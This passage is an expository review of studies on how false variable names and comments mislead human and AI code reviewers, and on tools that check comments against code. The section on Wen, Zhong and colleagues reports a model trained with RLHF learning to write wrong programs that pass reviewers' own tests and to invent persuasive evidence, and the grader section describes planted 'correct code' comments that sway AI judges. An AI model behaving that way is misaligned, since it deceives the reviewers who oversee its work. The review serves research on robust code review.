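Another ten programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They often tried an input that would break an assertion, but mostly to confirm that it was wrong when they already suspected so. This is a poor way to catch plausible mistakes, because a reader who suspects nothing has no reason to try such an input. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and those 12 included 7 of their 11 mistakes.

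Kaufman and colleagues also varied the comment that explained each assertion. Some programmers saw an exact comment, some saw one that was too strict, incomplete or false, and others saw none. Having a comment, even an exact one, did not significantly improve their judgments. Incomplete comments, which left out part of what the assertion tested, seemed to make their judgments worse. For example, the incomplete comment for a correct assertion about `common` described the result as sorted and coming from both lists, but left out that it has no repeats.

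The programmers judged 54% of the assertions correctly with incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, yet their average confidence was higher with incomplete comments (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). An incomplete comment may be persuasive because everything in it is true, so checking it against the assertion reveals no error. However, the statistically significant drop in accuracy was relative to exact comments (*p* = 0.037), and Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The evidence for the increase in confidence is stronger (*p* = 0.005).

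The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it does not show that people trust AI models too much. It may simply be harder to find an error than to confirm that there isn't one. The assertions also came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

Developers' general distrust of AI does not seem to solve this problem, since a person can distrust AI code in general and still not doubt a particular line. In the Stack Overflow survey, 46% distrusted the output of AI tools and 33% trusted it. But in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, neither programming experience nor experience with AI models predicted who would judge the assertions accurately.

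This experiment and the one by Li and colleagues seem to be the closest researchers have come to varying the comments on model-written code under review. Nobody appears to have given reviewers faulty model-written functions with true, false or no comments and counted how many they approved.

### Names suggested by software

Reverse engineers study programs whose source code they don't have, for example to find out what malware does. They often use a *decompiler*, which turns a finished program back into something like source code. The finished program usually doesn't contain the original variable names, so the decompiler supplies placeholders such as `VAR1` and `VAR2`.

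*DIRE* (2019) describes software that replaces the placeholder names in decompiled code with meaningful ones. The researchers built it using more than three million decompiled functions for which they knew the original names. The software relies on programmers' tendency to use the same names in similar code.

A suggested name is therefore a guess based on resemblance. Even with its missing line, `remove_duplicates` follows most of the usual pattern, so such software might well call the set `seen` although it stays empty. A human programmer who chose that name would at least have known what she meant the set to do. The software's suggestion would show only that the code looks like other code, which a reader who had recognized the pattern would already know. This is an inference, not a result from the *DIRE* experiments.

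Reverse engineers have reason to be careful. Several participants in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) chose to use a decompiler because it made code easier to read, although they knew it could introduce inaccuracies. They also made the code more readable as they worked by adding what they had found out, so a name added this way records something the reader has already investigated.

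But these descriptions of how reverse engineers work don't measure their mistakes. No trial appears to have tested whether wrong machine-suggested names mislead them. An experiment could test this by giving similar groups the same decompiled function, one with placeholder names, one with the original names and one with plausible but wrong suggestions, and asking each group what the function does.

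### Training a model to satisfy reviewers

Developers of AI models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people judge code by its appearance, this could teach a model to write code that looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea with a small coding model. (They are not the group that studied comments in Java projects.)

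In a pilot study, reviewers mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, instead of training it directly on human approval. This reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as two people agreed with each other. Ten students then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write tests and run the code.

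After the training, the students approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. They approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, compared with 29.6% before the training. They also spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise in approvals was not simply due to less effort.

The incorrect programs now often passed every test that a student wrote. They had also become harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, so the students depended more on their tests, which the model had learned to pass.

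Wen and colleagues do not mention comments or variable names in their explanation, which is unsurprising because the reward depended only on the results of two tests, which comments and the wording of names could not affect. Names may have had an indirect effect, since each helper function has a name that hints at its purpose. In one of their examples, students could easily find the mistake in the original model's program because it was inside a function called `check`. The trained model's program had no such function, so students had one fewer clue to the mistake's location.

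The same researchers trained a model to answer questions about long texts, and there the reward did depend on what people found convincing. The model gave a short argument for each answer, and training made its wrong answers more persuasive, partly because the model invented more believable evidence. A comment explaining why code is correct is a similar kind of argument. If developers rewarded a model for comments that reviewers approve of, its wrong comments might also become more persuasive, but this experiment did not test that.

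## Experiments on AI models that read misleading names and comments

Developers are starting to use AI models to review code as well as write it. If a model relies on names and comments as readily as a hurried person does, the two will tend to miss the same mistakes, and using the model as a second reviewer will add little protection. Models learn from large amounts of code in which most names and comments are true, so it makes sense for them to rely on both. The experiments test what happens when names or comments are false.

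### The basic design

As in the experiments on people, experimenters change a program's names or comments but not its behavior. They ask the model a question with a known answer, once before the change and once after, and compare its two answers.

This design suits models better than people. Someone who has studied a function named `remove_duplicates` will remember it when they read the same function renamed `f`, so researchers usually have to compare different people. A model retains nothing from one question to the next unless the experimenter supplies it, so the same model can be tested on both versions.

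Experiments on AI models, like those on people, also need a version of the code with meaningless names, to separate the harm done by false names from the effect of losing useful ones.

### Names from an unrelated function

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) use the term "lexical superstition" for giving too much weight to names. Their paper appeared in September 2026, but the four main models they tested date from 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo (January 2024 version), GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA3-70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

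They compared four versions of each function. The first kept its original names, and the second used words with similar meanings, so that `remove_duplicates(items)` might become `drop_repeats(elements)`. The third used placeholders, as in `func0(para0)`. In the fourth, the names came from a randomly chosen, unrelated function, so `remove_duplicates(items)` might become `send_email(recipients)`.

In one task, the model read a function and a short description and decided whether they matched. Half of the descriptions were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

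| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 71.5% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 71.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo with placeholders.)

Most of the mistakes were rejections of correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions with the original names, 59% with placeholders and 39% with misleading names. The model may have followed the false names, or strange names may have made it reject more descriptions in general.

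Shen and colleagues therefore had the models choose between two descriptions, one of the actual function and one of the function the false names came from.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

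The paper's best evidence comes from three models that did almost exactly as well with placeholders as with the original names, so the code itself contained enough information for them to choose correctly. When the names were misleading, these models picked the description that fitted the names in 21% to 27% of cases. Misleading names were therefore clearly worse for them than meaningless ones, but the evidence that the same is true of people comes from a handful of developers.

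When the models wrote their own summaries, the false names had only a partial effect on the wording. Summaries of the misleadingly named functions resembled the description of the unrelated function more than they resembled a random description, but they were still closer to the description of the actual function.

In another task, a model received the header and first lines of a function and had to complete it. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 succeeded 86% of the time with the original names, 89% with placeholders and 57% with misleading names. One of the functions was supposed to compute the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a list of numbers from their mean. With misleading names, it began like this:

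```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line computes a mean, which has nothing to do with even numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo still continued with code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference between the two counts. When given placeholders, it completed the function correctly.

This task is a less fair test than choosing between two descriptions, because the function was unfinished and the line computing the mean could have been the mistake. Feitelson's objection to the variable called `max` applies here too.

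Shen and colleagues also changed one name at a time and scored the summaries by how many words they shared with a human-written description. Changing the function's name lowered the score more than changing a parameter or a local variable, although the function's name appeared only about once in each piece of code. This is consistent with Brooks's idea that readers take their first hypothesis from the name. However, the people who wrote the descriptions probably took words from the function's name, so some of the drop may reflect different wording rather than worse understanding.

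False names did little harm when the answer was visible in nearby lines. In a supplementary test with 317 variables, Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the type of value a variable held, which they could work out from the surrounding code. Changing only that variable's name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Similarly, in the experiments on people, better names helped participants find semantic defects but not missing semicolons.

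Names drawn at random from another function are unlike most misleading names in real projects. The programmer who wrote `searchChars` was trying to describe the right function. A random name is further from what the code does, which could make it more harmful but should also make it easier to recognize as wrong.

### Attempts to reduce the effect of false names

Shen and colleagues tried two changes to their instructions. One added examples of renamed code with correct answers. The other warned the models that the names might be false and told them to replace every name with a placeholder before answering. Several scores on misleading names improved, and scores on the original names hardly changed. But no combination of these changes raised the scores on misleading names to the level of those on the original names. Even when a model renames everything first, the false names are still in the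 text it has read.

They also retrained three small models on code with placeholders in place of names. One of them, CodeT5, then wrote better summaries of misleadingly named code (its score rose from 11.7 to 15.0) but worse summaries of code with its original names (its score fell from 22.6 to 20.9). The model had learned to rely less on names, so it lost some of the benefit of accurate ones, which are much more common than misleading ones. Training on an equal mixture of original and placeholder code avoided this loss but raised the score on misleading names only to 12.3.

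### Comments that contradict a correct trace

Summaries and descriptions can be partly right, which makes them hard to score. In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead had models predict exactly what a Python function returns for a given input, a task with a single right answer. They used 800 short functions written by an AI model and 479 problems based on human solutions from the programming site LeetCode. The 17 models in the main comparison included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

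The researchers added false statements in three ways, none of which changed what the function returned. They wrote comments that misdescribed parts of the code, for example by saying that a loop had no effect. They put similar false descriptions in print statements, which display text when the program runs. They also wrote comments that gave a false hint about the result. The table shows the average share of correct answers that the models lost, so a model that fell from 60% to 45% correct would have lost 25%.

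| False statement | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Comment about the code | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Print statement about the code | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Hint about the result | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Replacing names with placeholders lowered scores less. The average drop was 8.2 percentage points for the LeetCode functions, which had meaningful names, and 2.4 points for the artificial ones, which were already called `f`.

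Step-by-step reasoning reduced the harm from all three kinds of false statement but did not remove it. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received this function with the input `[2, 3, 4, 3, 4]`:

```python
def alternatingSubarray(nums: List[int]) -> int:
    ans = -1
    n = len(nums)
    for i in range(n):
        delta = 1
        for j in range(i + 1, n):
            if nums[j] - nums[j - 1] == delta:
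                ans = max(ans, j - i + 1)
                delta = -delta
            else:
                break
    return ans  # The return value is 3
```

The function finds the longest stretch of numbers that goes up by one, down by one, up by one and so on. Here that stretch is 3, 4, 3, 4, so the function returns 4. Claude correctly traced `ans` as it rose to 2, then 3, then 4. It then wrote "Final value of ans is 3" and answered 3. Without the comment, it went through the same calculations and answered 4.

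The comment never appears in the written trace, so a person checking the trace would find the contradiction but not its cause. The example is also artificial, since programmers seldom write a comment that states the result for one particular input. It shows that a model can override its own correct calculation, but not how often an ordinary outdated comment would cause this.

Lam and colleagues then told three of the models to ignore comments. When GPT-4o answered LeetCode questions immediately, its accuracy was 64.5% without false comments, 45.7% with them, and 45.9% with both the comments and the instruction. The instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 more when it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy with false comments rose from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% it scored without the comments.

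The abstract of the published version, *CodeCrash*, reports an average loss of 23.2%, or 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning, and attributes it to reliance on misleading language. That may not be the only cause. In the earlier version, half the weight of a nearly identical average came from a test with no false statements. That test combined placeholder names with rewritten conditions and useless code, so the average also reflects trouble with untidy programs.

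### Models trained to reason at length

Lam and colleagues also tested three models from early 2025 that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table gives their accuracy on the LeetCode questions. The last column compares their average output length, in tokens, without false statements and with false hints.

| Model | No false statements | False comments | False hints | Tokens |
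|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 94.4% | 71.6% | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.9% | 1,518 → 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B resisted nearly all the false hints, but their reasoning became more than twice as long. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse, and when the hint was false it gave more wrong answers with high effort than with low effort, even though it reasoned for much longer. More reasoning doesn't always protect a model, perhaps because it gives the model more chances to find reasons to accept the hint. These figures come from a single run of each model.

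On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B failed to stop reasoning. In one of them, the function returned −1, but its comment gave the result as 12. The model worked out −1 twice before it mentioned the comment. It then repeated the calculation, got −1 each time, and began to search for combinations of numbers that added up to 12. Eventually it wrote "Hmm" thousands of times until it was cut off. A person in this position would probably run the function, which the model could not do.

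### Models that grade code

The practical risk in code review is that a comment changes the verdict. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using solutions that people had submitted to a programming contest. They chose 200 problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and removed the existing comments. Six models read the task and a solution, explained their reasoning and judged whether the solution was correct. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

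The researchers made six kinds of change that did not affect how each solution behaved. This table shows how often two of the models approved Python solutions, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Change | GPT-4o: correct code approved | GPT-4o: incorrect code approved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct code approved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect code approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
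| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Long random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| An unused extra function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

A comment with the words "correct code" made both models approve more solutions, including more wrong ones, and made their approval less informative. GPT-4o's approval multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 2.3 (84.7 / 36.9) without the comment and by about 1.9 with it. A comment claiming that an expert wrote the code had almost no effect on either model, but one claiming that a beginner wrote it made both harsher.

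One of the incorrect solutions was meant to calculate how many power strips somebody needs to turn one wall socket into a given number of sockets. The program printed 0 in some cases where one strip was necessary, so the grading model rejected it. After Moon and colleagues added "correct code" at the top, the model noticed the bug again, writing that the output was 0 "though logically it should be 1", but approved the program.

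The opposite happened with a correct solution that calculated a travel time using a formula ending in `- 1 + 5`. The model approved it at first, but rejected it once comments misdescribed the code. According to the model, the formula should have ended in `+ 4`, which is equivalent. The explanation reads like a justification for a verdict that the comments had already suggested.

Comments that misdescribe the task had the largest effect on how the models judged correct code, but some of the resulting rejections are reasonable. A human reviewer might also reject a change whose comments contradict the code. However, the models had to judge only whether the code did the task, and in the published example the model objected to the formula.

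Random names such as `zhVMfD` made the models more lenient overall, which is hard to imagine in a person. Moon and colleagues suggest that the models associate long names with sophisticated code. In a further test, they added eight unused functions to each Python solution, and the share of incorrect solutions that Gemini 2.0 Flash approved rose from about 37% to 53%.

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more resistant, partly because the false task descriptions reduced GPT-4o's accuracy more on average than GPT-4o-mini's. But the comparison depends on the measure. In Python, the false descriptions lowered approval of correct code by about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and 25 for GPT-4o-mini. Without them, GPT-4o-mini approved only 42% of that code, so it lost more than half of its approvals, while GPT-4o lost less than a third.

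The researchers also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before it judged the Python solutions. This reduced the effect of false task descriptions, but "correct code" still raised approval of incorrect solutions by 6.7 points. Average accuracy on unaltered code also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. The model only reasoned about what would happen if the program ran, without running its tests, and a misleading comment can affect that reasoning too.

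Some comments that a reviewing model reads were written by other models, and they may present a bug as intended behavior, as in the `last_items` example. A January 2026 study found that comments generated from buggy code did not help models repair it and could hinder them. In an April 2026 case study, a model reconstructed some code and kept names that were plausible but wrong.

### Whether the results apply to current models

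None of the experiments described here that published figures tested a model released in 2026, so their error rates may not apply to current models. In the *CodeCrash* tests, larger and newer models generally lost less accuracy than smaller and older ones, which suggests that the weakness may have partly faded. This isn't certain, because o3-mini answered nearly every question correctly until it read a comment containing a false hint. *TREAT*, a broader evaluation from October 2025, also reports "severe robustness issues" in existing models on coding tasks.

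The models in these experiments also had no tools. A coding agent that can run `alternatingSubarray([2, 3, 4, 3, 4])` will see that it returns 4, even if the comment beside it is false. But a false comment may lead the agent to think it doesn't need to run the function. To test this, researchers would need to give agents the same misleading code and record both their verdicts and whether they ran it.

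### People and models on the same obfuscated code

*Obfuscation* means deliberately rewriting code to make it hard to read without changing what it does. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) used it to compare seven small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. The students and models predicted the output of 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript.

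Each function had five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with the original names but *flattened* control flow, and one with both meaningless names and flattened control flow. Flattening breaks the code into pieces and hides the order in which they run. The table includes the two models that did best.

| Readers | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Meaningless names and flattened |
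|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| Least experienced students | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |

Flattened code was harder than the original for both students and models. Le and colleagues also report that models trained to reason tended to have trouble with the same tasks as the students, whereas models trained mainly to follow instructions or write code did not. This difference may be partly an artifact, because the instruction and coding models never got more than a quarter of the answers right, and a model that fails most tasks can't show much of a pattern in which tasks are harder for it.

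The clearest difference is that misleading names caused more trouble for the small models than for the students. As a group, the students did about as well with misleading names as with meaningless ones. The two best models scored 10 to 12 points lower with the misleading names, and DeepSeek's model did worse with misleading names than with flattened code.

Le and colleagues suggest that experienced students rely more on the structure of code than on its names, because these students did best when the names were misleading. Relying on structure could explain why the names did them no harm, but not why they scored 15 points higher than on the original code. The names may have looked odd enough to make the students trace the code more carefully. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since the result comes from only the most experienced members of a group of 50.

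The models' scores are also averages over 21 sets of instructions, some of which deliberately distracted the models or limited the length of their answers, so the scores may understate what the models could do. Both students and models had to give an exact output, so the students' resistance to misleading names may not carry over to ordinary code review.

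## Methods for checking names and comments against behavior

Neither people nor AI models reliably ignore false names or comments, so researchers have built programs that compare the text with the code. These programs need evidence of what the code does and must turn the English into a testable claim.

### Rules, tests and statistics

Lin Tan's group used a program called iComment to find the 60 contradictions between comments and code about locks and function calls in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) explain that searching for keywords was not enough. The comment "returns -EBUSY if a lock is held" mentions a held lock but isn't an instruction to hold one. The researchers therefore sorted a sample of comments by hand, and the program learned from the sample how to match other comments to 12 templates, such as "a function's caller must hold a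 certain lock".

The program can turn the comment "Caller must hold instance lock!" above `reset_hardware` into a rule by filling in the names. It then follows the possible paths through the code and looks for a call to `reset_hardware` made without holding the lock. It extracted 1,832 rules from the four projects and reported 98 contradictions, of which 38 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from misread comments and others from mistakes in analyzing the code.

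A later program, @tComment (Shin Hwei Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012), runs the code instead. It checks what Java documentation says about `null`, the value that stands for "no object". If a word such as "not" or "never" occurs within three words of "null", @tComment predicts that the function will raise an error when it receives `null`. Otherwise it usually predicts that the function will run normally. It then calls the function with randomly generated inputs and compares the outcome with the prediction.

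@tComment flagged 68 tests, and 29 of them revealed real contradictions. In one false alarm, the documentation described a filter as "if non-null, used to permit documents to be collected", and the program interpreted "non" as forbidding `null`. Its warnings were correct much more often when it predicted an error and none occurred (22 of 30 cases) than when it predicted normal behavior and an error occurred (4 of 34).

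Running a function shows its actual behavior, but only on the inputs tried. @tComment extracted 2,479 claims about `null` from comments and tested 433 of them. Jdoctor, presented in *Translating code comments to procedure specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018), used the same general approach. It translated Java documentation into formal conditions with a *precision* of 92% (the share of its translations that were right) and a *recall* of 83% (the share of documented conditions it captured). A test generator that used these conditions found more defects and raised fewer false alarms.

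Names are usually too short to state a rule. In 2009, Einar Høst and Bjarte Østvold proposed using statistics instead. They compared Java methods with similar names on simple properties, such as whether they return a value or contain a loop, and looked for methods that broke a strong pattern. For example, if nearly every method whose name starts with `is` returns true or false, one that returns a number is suspicious.

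Nobody has to write these rules by hand, but they describe what programmers usually do, which may not be what readers expect. For example, a checker that learned from the projects Arnaoudova and colleagues studied might not flag a `checkTotal` method that can't report a problem, because such methods were common in those projects. It would probably also miss the bug in `remove_duplicates`, since the faulty and correct versions both contain a loop and a test and return a list.

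### METAMON, step by step

METAMON runs the code and uses a language model to interpret the English. Lee, An and Yoo (2025) built it for Java, but the same steps would work for `remove_duplicates`.

METAMON first selects functions whose documentation describes both the inputs and the result. A test generator called EvoSuite then calls each function and records what it returns. For `remove_duplicates`, it might produce this test:

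```python
assert remove_duplicates([3, 3, 5]) == [3, 3, 5]
```

The test passes because it records the function's current behavior, including the bug. METAMON gives the language model the documentation and the test, but not the function's body, and prompts it to judge whether the assertion is correct according to the documentation. It also prompts the model to judge the reversed assertion, in which `!=` replaces `==`. The model generates a series of reasoning steps and outputs "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable", five times for each version.

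For the original assertion, "correct" scores +1, "undecidable" 0 and "incorrect" −1. For the reversed assertion, "correct" scores −1 and "incorrect" +1. METAMON averages the points, so a score of −1 means every answer pointed to a contradiction.

| Assertion | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The result is `[3, 3, 5]` | 3 incorrect, 1 undecidable, 1 correct | −2 |
| The result is not `[3, 3, 5]` | 4 correct, 1 incorrect | −3 |

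The score is −5 / 10 = −0.5. At the most lenient threshold Lee and colleagues report, METAMON flags any score of −0.1 or below, so it would flag this function.

When the researchers used only the original question, without the reversed one, low scores were no better than chance at identifying wrong results.

The model never sees the function body, so the familiar loop can't affect its answer. But METAMON would find this bug only if EvoSuite generated a test using a list with a repeated value. It might not, because EvoSuite generates tests to run as much of the code as possible, and `[3, 5]` already runs every line of the faulty function, since `item not in seen` is always true. The recorded result would be `[3, 5]`, which fits the docstring.

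To evaluate METAMON, Lee and colleagues inserted small faults into working code from five Java projects and left the documentation unchanged. In one case, a function that should extract the package name `line` from `line.separator` returned `ine`. They collected 4,741 tests that recorded wrong results and the same number that recorded right ones. In every contradictory case the documentation was right and the code wrong, so the experiment measured how well METAMON finds bugs, not how well it finds outdated comments.

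At the lenient threshold, METAMON had a recall of 0.48 and a precision of 0.722. At those rates, it would find 48 of 100 real contradictions and raise 18 or 19 false alarms.

METAMON used GPT-3.5, an older language model. In 21 cases, METAMON labeled a wrong result correct with high confidence, and the researchers attributed 16 of these errors to the model's faulty reasoning. In one, the model treated a half as less than a third. GPT-4 did better on cases of this kind, and current models would presumably do better still.

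### False alarms when most comments are true

Half the tests in METAMON's evaluation contradicted the documentation, which is probably far more than in a real project. This matters because precision depends on how common contradictions are. If *r* is the share of contradictions, *R* the recall and *F* the share of consistent cases that the program wrongly flags, then

precision = *rR* / (*rR* + (1 − *r*)*F*).

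With *r* = 0.5, the precision of 0.722 and recall of 0.48 give

*F* = 0.48 × (1 − 0.722) / 0.722 ≈ 0.185.

METAMON therefore wrongly flagged about 18.5% of the consistent cases. Suppose that 50 comments in a project of 1,000 are false, and that METAMON performs as it did in the evaluation. It would find 24 of the 50 but also flag about 176 of the 950 true comments, so 24 of its roughly 200 reports would be correct, a precision of 12%. Picking comments at random would be right 5% of the time, so METAMON helps, but a developer would still have to read about eight reports for each false comment she finds.

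A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If METAMON flags only scores of −0.4 or below, its precision in the evaluation rises to 0.926, but its recall falls to 0.199.

The same problem affects programs that check descriptions of code changes. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn true descriptions into false ones, then tested whether six open models could tell the two apart. On average, the models recognized 86% of the false descriptions but wrongly flagged 36% of the true ones. Their average precision was still 80%, because false descriptions made up about 63% of the test set (estimated from these averages).

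This table shows what each checker would report if 50 out of 1,000 comments or descriptions were false.

| Checker | False texts found | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| METAMON, lenient threshold | 24 | 176 | 12% |
| METAMON, stricter threshold | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Six models checking change descriptions (average) | 43 | 344 | 11% |

These estimates assume that each checker would do as well on real mistakes as on artificial ones. They also treat each comment as a single case, but METAMON classifies individual tests, and a function may have several. If METAMON ran five tests on a correct function and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Its errors on one function are probably related, which would lower the figure.

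The six models were better at detecting a wrong file or component than a wrong purpose, although the purpose is what readers most need from a description. Even a perfect comparison of the description with the code change would sometimes miss the danger. In 2018, somebody added a package to `event-stream`, a popular JavaScript library. Zhang and colleagues say the description presented the change as a routine update, but the package contained hidden code that stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets. A checker could have detected that the description left out the new package, but it would have had to examine the package itself to find the theft.

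### Tools that rewrite comments

Some tools look for contradictions when someone changes the code. CCISolver, by Zhong and colleagues, takes the old code, the new code and the old comment as input. A small trained model predicts whether the change has made the comment false, and a larger language model rewrites the flagged comments. This division of work made the whole process about 36% faster than using a large model for both steps.

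The small model's *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall, was 89.5%. If its precision and recall were both about 0.9 on a balanced test set, then in a project where 5% of comments were false, only about a third of the comments it flagged would be false. But false comments may be more common than that among functions that have just changed. CCISolver can't help with a function that was wrong from the start, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

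In a human evaluation, 65% of CCISolver's rewritten comments were successful, compared with 59% and 49% for two other tools. LLMCup, by Ge and colleagues, only rewrites comments. GPT-4o suggests several versions, and a smaller model chooses one. The chosen version matched the developer's new comment word for word in 38% of cases, compared with 26% and 18% for two older tools.

Word-for-word similarity to the developer's comment is a poor measure of a tool's comment, because the developer's may be worse. In one JetBrains method, the developer forgot to explain the new true-or-false result, but LLMCup explained it. Human judges also rated LLMCup's comments higher than the developers' on average.

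A more serious problem is that these tools update comments to match the new code even when that code is wrong. If somebody accidentally deletes `seen.add(item)` from a working `remove_duplicates`, the tool may change the docstring to "Return a copy of items". The new docstring is accurate, but replacing the old one removes one of the few signs of the mistake.

### What a reviewer can do by hand

A reviewer approving one function can test a single claim more thoroughly than someone searching a thousand comments for false ones. The simplest change she can make is to read the body before the docstring. This takes almost no extra effort, though she has to start without knowing what the code is for. It would help little with `remove_duplicates`, because she would still see the function's name and the loop also looks like it removes duplicates.

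A reader can hide the comments and replace the names with meaningless ones, so that `remove_duplicates` becomes `f` and the set `seen` becomes `b`. She then has to work out what `b` holds from the code itself. Afterward she has to restore the docstring, because the code is wrong only if it doesn't do what the docstring says.

Software can do the renaming in seconds, but the reader loses the help of every true name along with the false ones. Avidan and Feitelson's developers generally took longer over `reverse` when they started with letters, but they made fewer mistakes about `replaceChars`. That experiment is the nearest thing to a trial of hiding names from reviewers, and it is very small. It makes more sense to hide names on a second reading of important code than to do it routinely. (Renaming also reduced the harm to AI models without removing it.)

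The reviewer could also write down what the code does and compare her description with the docstring. If she writes "removes duplicates", she has only recorded her first guess, and the comparison will seem to confirm that guess. Writing down where each variable gets its contents works better. For `seen`, she would have to write that it starts empty and nothing is ever added to it, which exposes the bug. This takes several minutes even for a short function, and much longer for a complicated one.

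In 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby published an experiment on *stepwise abstraction*, in which readers describe small pieces of a program, combine the descriptions and compare the result with the specification. The 32 professional programmers found more faults this way than with either of two testing methods. But the experiment did not compare stepwise abstraction with ordinary reading or examine misleading names or comments.

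Tracing one input by hand usually takes less time, but she should pick an input for which the function would give a different answer if the docstring's claim were false. Tracing `[3, 5]` gives `[3, 5]`, which is what the docstring leads her to expect, but a function that merely copied the list would return the same thing. `[3, 3, 5]` is a better choice because removing duplicates gives `[3, 5]` and copying gives `[3, 3, 5]`. She may still make a mistake in the trace. The students in Le and colleagues' comparison correctly predicted the output of ordinary short functions only 40.5% of the time.

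Running the function avoids that risk:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([3, 3, 5]) == [3, 5]
```

This test fails immediately. It takes a few seconds to write and run if the function works on its own, but longer if it needs a database or a particular device. Some claims are hard to test this way. For example, a program that calls `reset_hardware` without the lock may work hundreds of times before another part of the program uses the device at the wrong moment.

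Many random tests can still miss a bug that one well-chosen test would expose. A list of three random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has only a 0.3% chance of containing a repeat, so 100 such lists would expose the bug in `remove_duplicates` only about 26% of the time. If the numbers ranged from 1 to 5, a single list would have a 52% chance of exposing it.

The reviewer should also work out the expected result before she runs the function. If she runs it first and copies the output into her test, she will record any bug in that output as correct behavior. EvoSuite deliberately generates assertions from the code's current behavior in this way.

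People who can run tests don't always choose good ones, as the students who judged programs for Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed. A useful experiment would tell one group of reviewers always to try an input that would expose a false claim, and let another group review as usual. No trial appears to have tested this method on code with misleading names or comments, nor the methods of reading the body first or hiding the comments.

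### Deciding which side is wrong

All these methods can show that the text and the code disagree, but not which is wrong. In Mozilla, iComment found the comment "Caller must hold cache lock when calling this" above the function `ConvertToSID`, and another function that released the lock before calling it. This looks the same as the `reset_hardware` case in Linux, but the Linux developers fixed their code, while a Mozilla developer replied that he should have removed the comment.

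iComment guesses which side is wrong by counting. If most of the relevant code follows a rule (80%, for example), it treats the exceptions as bugs, and if most of the code breaks the rule, it suspects the comment. This is sensible, but the majority can be wrong, and Tan and colleagues write that it is often hard to be sure without asking the developers. The developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 contradictions when the paper appeared.

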